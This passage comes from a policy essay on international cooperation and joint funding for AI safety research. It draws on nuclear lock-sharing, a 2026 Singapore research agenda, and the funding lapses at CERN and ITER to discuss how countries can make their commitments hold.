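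The study compares four areas of research and finds that two of them, verification and shared protocols (agreed procedures for safety work), seem well suited to cooperation. Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had them too.

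American and Chinese scientists already work together on AI safety. Since 2017, according to the same study, Americans have written more AI safety papers with co-authors in China than in any other country, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. In May 2026, researchers from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei contributed to a common research agenda at a meeting in Singapore. They agreed that open-weight models are a shared problem, because nobody can recall one after its release. Their priorities include finding ways to permanently remove dangerous knowledge from such models and screening synthetic DNA orders worldwide.

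The Singapore agenda lists shared research priorities, but rivals could not safely carry out all of them together. For example, it calls for studies of how much a model helps someone who wants to build a weapon, which rivals would want to keep secret from each other. The agenda excludes sensitive intellectual property from the area of mutual interest, and it does not commit anyone to spend money.

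Countries can get part of the benefit without a common fund. Each could agree to pay its own laboratories to study certain dangers and share only the conclusions or the testing procedures. This reveals less than joint research, and each country spends its money domestically. But no country can easily tell whether the others have done the work. Verification research is a good candidate for a first joint fund partly because it could make these looser agreements more credible later.

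### Making promises stick

Governments can also change their minds after agreeing to pay. Spain left CERN in 1969 and did not return until 1983. The United States pulled out of ITER, the international experimental fusion reactor project, in the late 1990s and rejoined in 2003. In December 2007, Congress cut the US contribution for the 2008 budget year to a small fraction of the planned amount. ITER is about nine years behind schedule, but only partly because its members broke their promises.

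Such interruptions may harm safety research less than they harm a reactor, because a fund can make small, separate grants. If a partner refuses to pay for the next sixty projects, the first sixty can continue, whereas a half-built reactor is useless. But researchers will hesitate to build a career around grants that may not be offered again, and the Alignment Project's missing second round shows how soon that doubt can arise.

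A fund could hold each year's contributions in a common account and start spending only when every member has paid. In the earlier example of four small countries that each owed $250 million, no country could then withhold its share and let the others start without it. The account would not make countries join, so the fund would also need to offer members a benefit that outsiders don't get, such as the right to compete for grants, a say in what the fund studies or the use of its computers. It should still share its safety methods with outsiders, because members are safer when developers in every country use them.
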